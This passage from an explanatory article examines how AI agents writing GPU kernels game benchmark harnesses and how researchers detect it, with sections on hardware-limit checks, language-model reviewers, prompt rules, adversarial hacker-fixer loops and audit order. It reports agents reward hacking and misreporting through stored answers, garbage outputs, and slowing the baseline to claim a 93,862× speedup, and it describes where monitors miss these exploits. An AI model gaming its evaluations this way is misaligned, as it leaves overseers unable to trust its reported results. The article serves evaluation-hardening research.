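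The limit can also raise false alarms. SOLAR uses only the sizes of the matrices, not the values in them, so it would count a full multiplication for the diagonal-matrix task. CUDA-L1's genuine 64× kernel would then appear to run faster than the hardware allows. A time below the limit shows that a kernel skipped some of the expected work, but someone still has to check whether that work was necessary.

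Missed exploits are the bigger problem. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* gave GPT models 40 attempts at each of 59 KernelBench tasks, and most of the exploits were too slow to beat the limit. In one setup, GPT-5.2 had a geometric mean speedup of 2.85× after a language model reviewed the code and the researchers removed the exploits. Without that review, the mean would have been 5.34×. If exploits had won on a third of the tasks, they would have overstated the speedup on those tasks by an average factor of about 6.6. An exploit can easily overstate the speedup that much without beating the limit if PyTorch's runtime on the task is far above it.

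### What counts as a new measurement?

After the limit check, the next step is to measure the kernel again, but repeating the same test rarely exposes an exploit. Wafer retested its 104.89× kernel with the same checks, and it passed again. How the test should change depends on why the score is too high.

| Why the score is too high | Does repeating the test reveal it? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
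| Lucky timing | Usually | Nothing, but time the baseline again too |
| Work outside the timed interval | No | The timer |
| Stored answers | No | The input between timed runs |
| Answers that are right only on the test inputs | No | The range of inputs |
| A reference answer within the kernel's reach | No | The process or memory the kernel runs in |

*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that speed up scientific code, switches between different inputs during the timed runs, so an answer stored from the previous run is wrong for the next one. During the search, the agent can ask for its speedup but never sees the program's output. The final grade uses inputs generated from a secret random seed not used during the search.

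Lin and colleagues keep submissions from accessing the reference answer by calculating it separately and running each submission in its own process. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a simpler precaution against kernels that read the answer from reused memory. The harness keeps the reference answer in memory until it has finished the comparison, so the GPU can't reassign that memory to the kernel.

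Another option is to test the kernel inside a working language model. *RealisticTritonBench* does this and measures how quickly and accurately the model responds. Work that an ordinary timer misses then either delays the response or makes it wrong. However, a real speedup in a small operation may be too small to notice in the whole system.

A test with fresh inputs and an accurate timer can still miss a rule violation. When *HPCAgent-Bench* left a GPU visible during tests meant for CPUs, two programs used the GPU. The answers and running times can both be correct in such a case, but the comparison is invalid because the baseline ran on slower hardware. The remedy was to hide the GPU.

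A second harness is useful only if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. Two harnesses that each miss 10% of exploits for unrelated reasons together miss only 1%, but if one is a copy of the other, they still miss 10%. Copying is common. Wafer took most of its checks from DeepReinforce, and many groups build on KernelBench's code.

### How reliable are language models as reviewers?

Some faults don't show up in the output. *KernelAudit* (2026) examined six programs that validate AI-written kernels and found that output checks alone can't determine whether a kernel follows the rules about how it does the work. For example, a kernel that calls PyTorch gives the right answer even if the rules forbid the call. Finding these faults requires reading the code, and because a search can produce thousands of kernels, research groups usually have a language model do it.

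Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the reviewer when training CUDA-L1. They ran it only when a score suddenly jumped, and gave it the three most similar cases from a growing collection of known exploits. It caught just over 60% of exploits. In the earlier worked example, a reviewer that caught 60% would miss 200 of the 500 exploits scoring above 10×. Only 4 genuine kernels score that high, so 98% of the remaining scores above 10× would still be false.

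Other reviewers have done better on easier material. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of short programming-contest problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known exploits on the problems with clear rules, but the paper warns that others have had less success with larger programs. Kernels are short, like contest solutions, but judging one requires knowing how the GPU, the timer and the test inputs work.

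A second reviewer adds limited protection because both reviewers can make the same mistake. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge whether agents had used them. The two models agreed on 93.6% of runs. In a comparison with human judgments on 25 mostly difficult cases, each model matched the human in 19. The models agreed in 23 of those cases, and in 5 of the 23 they were both wrong. The 25 cases weren't a random sample, so the error rate over all runs is probably much lower. That lower rate may not apply to the kernel at the top of a ranking, however, because it isn't randomly chosen either.

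*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) combines a fixed rule with a language model. A program first traces the code from its starting point and gives a reward of zero unless it finds a custom kernel. GPT-5 then reviews whatever passes, using a list of known tricks and an "unknown" category for new ones. The program looks only for the kernel's name, so it would accept a kernel in a branch that never runs, which GPT-5 can notice when it reads the code. However, GPT-5 was also the model being trained, and a model may well overlook the same things when reviewing code as when writing it.

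All six tricks that Tehrani and colleagues describe are ways to avoid writing a useful kernel, and none interferes with the timer. Any such list reflects the models tested so far. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, kernels that return a fixed or stored answer were flagged 104 to 139 times per setup with GPT-5.2 but were rare with weaker models. That study's reviewer also received the hardware-limit calculation, so it could compare the code with the amount of work the task should take. Giving the reviewer that calculation seems a better safeguard against new tricks than adding to the list of known ones.

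Lin and colleagues require a person to review any kernel before it becomes a new baseline. But reviewers can judge only the code they can read, and some submissions carried compiled machine code disguised as text, which makes the visible source almost irrelevant.

### Can instructions prevent exploits?

Researchers can also tell the agents not to cheat. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* added rules to every agent's first prompt after false speedups above 1,000× appeared. The rules forbade storing answers, reusing results between runs and taking shortcuts that work only on the test samples. If a kernel relied on stored results that could also benefit a real user, the agent had to report separate times with and without them.

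Nobody on the team reviewed the kernel code, so the team relied heavily on these rules and the harness. The best evidence that they worked is the contest's official result for one kernel, which was not far below the team's own figure. That result doesn't show how much the prompt contributed.

Li and colleagues found that changing the prompt wasn't enough to fix CUDA-L1's timing flaw, so they had to change the timer. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* uses instructions only alongside code inspection and isolation, and its instructions also cover the notes that agents save for later attempts. This is sensible because an exploit in those notes can spread through the rest of a search. Instructions can make exploits rarer, but they don't lower the score of an exploit that appears anyway.

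### Why do the winners exploit whatever flaws remain?

In the earlier example with 1% exploits, a search of 100 candidates had a 63% chance of producing at least one. With a new check that catches nine exploits in ten, the chance that at least one gets through falls to under 10%. If the search then grows to 1,000 candidates, the chance returns to 63%, and any exploit that wins is one the check missed.

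Wafer's kernel requested 65,792 bytes of fast on-chip memory, 256 more than AMD's MI300X allows, so some of its working data was whatever happened to be in memory. AMD's software ran it anyway, and it returned garbage in 0.020 milliseconds. The last step was a softmax over 16,384 numbers, so the correct outputs average about 0.00006. The correctness check allowed errors of up to 0.001, so almost any set of small numbers would pass.

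Wafer already tried to catch work hidden from the timer by running each kernel several times and comparing the running times, but it discarded the outputs. It became suspicious of this kernel only because the score looked wrong. It then began comparing the outputs too and rejecting any kernel whose outputs differed between runs, which caught this kernel because its garbage output changed each time.

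Checking the reported time against the hardware limit would also have caught it. The weights for the first step alone take up 1.07 gigabytes, and the MI300X can move 5.3 terabytes per second, so reading them takes at least 0.2 milliseconds. The kernel's reported time for the whole computation was a tenth of that. PyTorch must have taken about 2.1 milliseconds, so no genuine kernel could have scored much above 10×.

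Comparing outputs across runs doesn't fix the loose tolerance. A kernel that returned 0.00006 everywhere would give the same answer each time and could still pass. Now that kernels with varying garbage fail, this kind of exploit could win. The new check may also reject some correct kernels, because a GPU can add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the last digits.

Flaws like this are common in other benchmarks too. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave three leading models 1,968 command-line tasks and told them to pass the tests without doing the work. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%) without seeing the test code. This measures how many tasks can be exploited, and agents trying to solve the tasks would presumably cheat less often. Many of the 323 tasks had several unrelated flaws, so fixing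 one would leave the others.

Zhong and colleagues then automated the repairs. One model attacks the tests, another repairs them, and a legitimate solution has to pass before the system keeps the repair. They tried this on KernelBench and counted an attack as successful if its reported speedup was at least 12×. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 76% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 61% before the repairs, and neither succeeded afterwards.

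The zero is impressive, but it covers only the very top of the ranking, because an exploit that scores 5× counts as a failed attack. The attacking model was also still finding new exploits when the experiment stopped after 14 rounds. It could read the test code, and on one task it slowed down the baseline and reported a speedup of 93,862×. None of 49 attempts without access to the test code found that approach.

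The repairs also made the tests reject honest solutions. The final version of the tests initially rejected every honest kernel, because the honest solution used to check the repairs didn't load its code in the usual way. After the researchers relaxed two of the repairs, 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's passed, and the attacks still failed. On a set of command-line tasks, the repairs reduced successful attacks from 39% to 17%, but also reduced the share of honest attempts that passed from 76% to 65%.

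### In what order should the checks come?

An audit should start with the highest score, because exploits are most concentrated there and that score is the most likely to be the headline result. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* did this for Sakana's archive by having a language model review the fastest correct kernel for each task. If that kernel failed the review, the next fastest was reviewed, until one passed or none were left.

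Working down the list also has a weakness, because the audit ends the first time the reviewer mistakes an exploit for a genuine kernel. If the five fastest kernels are all exploits and the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all five is only 8%, so the audit will accept an exploit 92% of the time. In the earlier example of 100,000 kernels, roughly 430 exploits outscore the best genuine kernel. Even a reviewer that catches 99% of exploits would almost certainly accept one before reaching the genuine kernel.

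It is therefore better to remove exploits by type than one at a time. Later attempts often inherit an exploit from an earlier one, so finding one can expose many others. If those 430 exploits use only five tricks, finding one example of each trick is enough to remove them all. After each removal, a different kernel ranks first and may depend on another flaw, so the ranking and every average based on it need recalculating before the audit continues.

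If an exploit appeared early, the search may have spent most of its attempts refining it, and the best kernel left after re-ranking may be a poor early draft. In that case the harness needs repairing and the search needs to start again.

At least one check should stay out of both the search and the audit, so that kernels have not already been selected for passing it. The secret seed in *HPCAgent-Bench* works this way. By contrast, under Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, a language model will review every passing run in its ranking of command-line agents, and entrants can dispute the verdicts. The organisers also plan to publish the reviewer so that entrants can try it before submitting. Publishing it is fairer to honest entrants, but it also lets others revise an exploit until it passes.

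A hidden check becomes less reliable the more it is used. If a team tries 100 candidates on it and keeps the first that passes, the check has become part of the search. The team should therefore run it only on the finalist. If the finalist fails, the team can add the check to its ordinary ones, but it needs a new hidden check for the next finalist.

The easiest checks should come first. Comparing a running time with the hardware limit takes minutes, building a separate harness takes longer, and careful reading by an expert takes the most effort. Automatic flags can limit how many submissions people have to read. *HPCAgent-Bench* sent only 54 of its 10,633 graded submissions to people for inspection. People should also read a few randomly chosen entries from lower in the ranking, because an exploit that only doubles a kernel's score may not trigger any flag.
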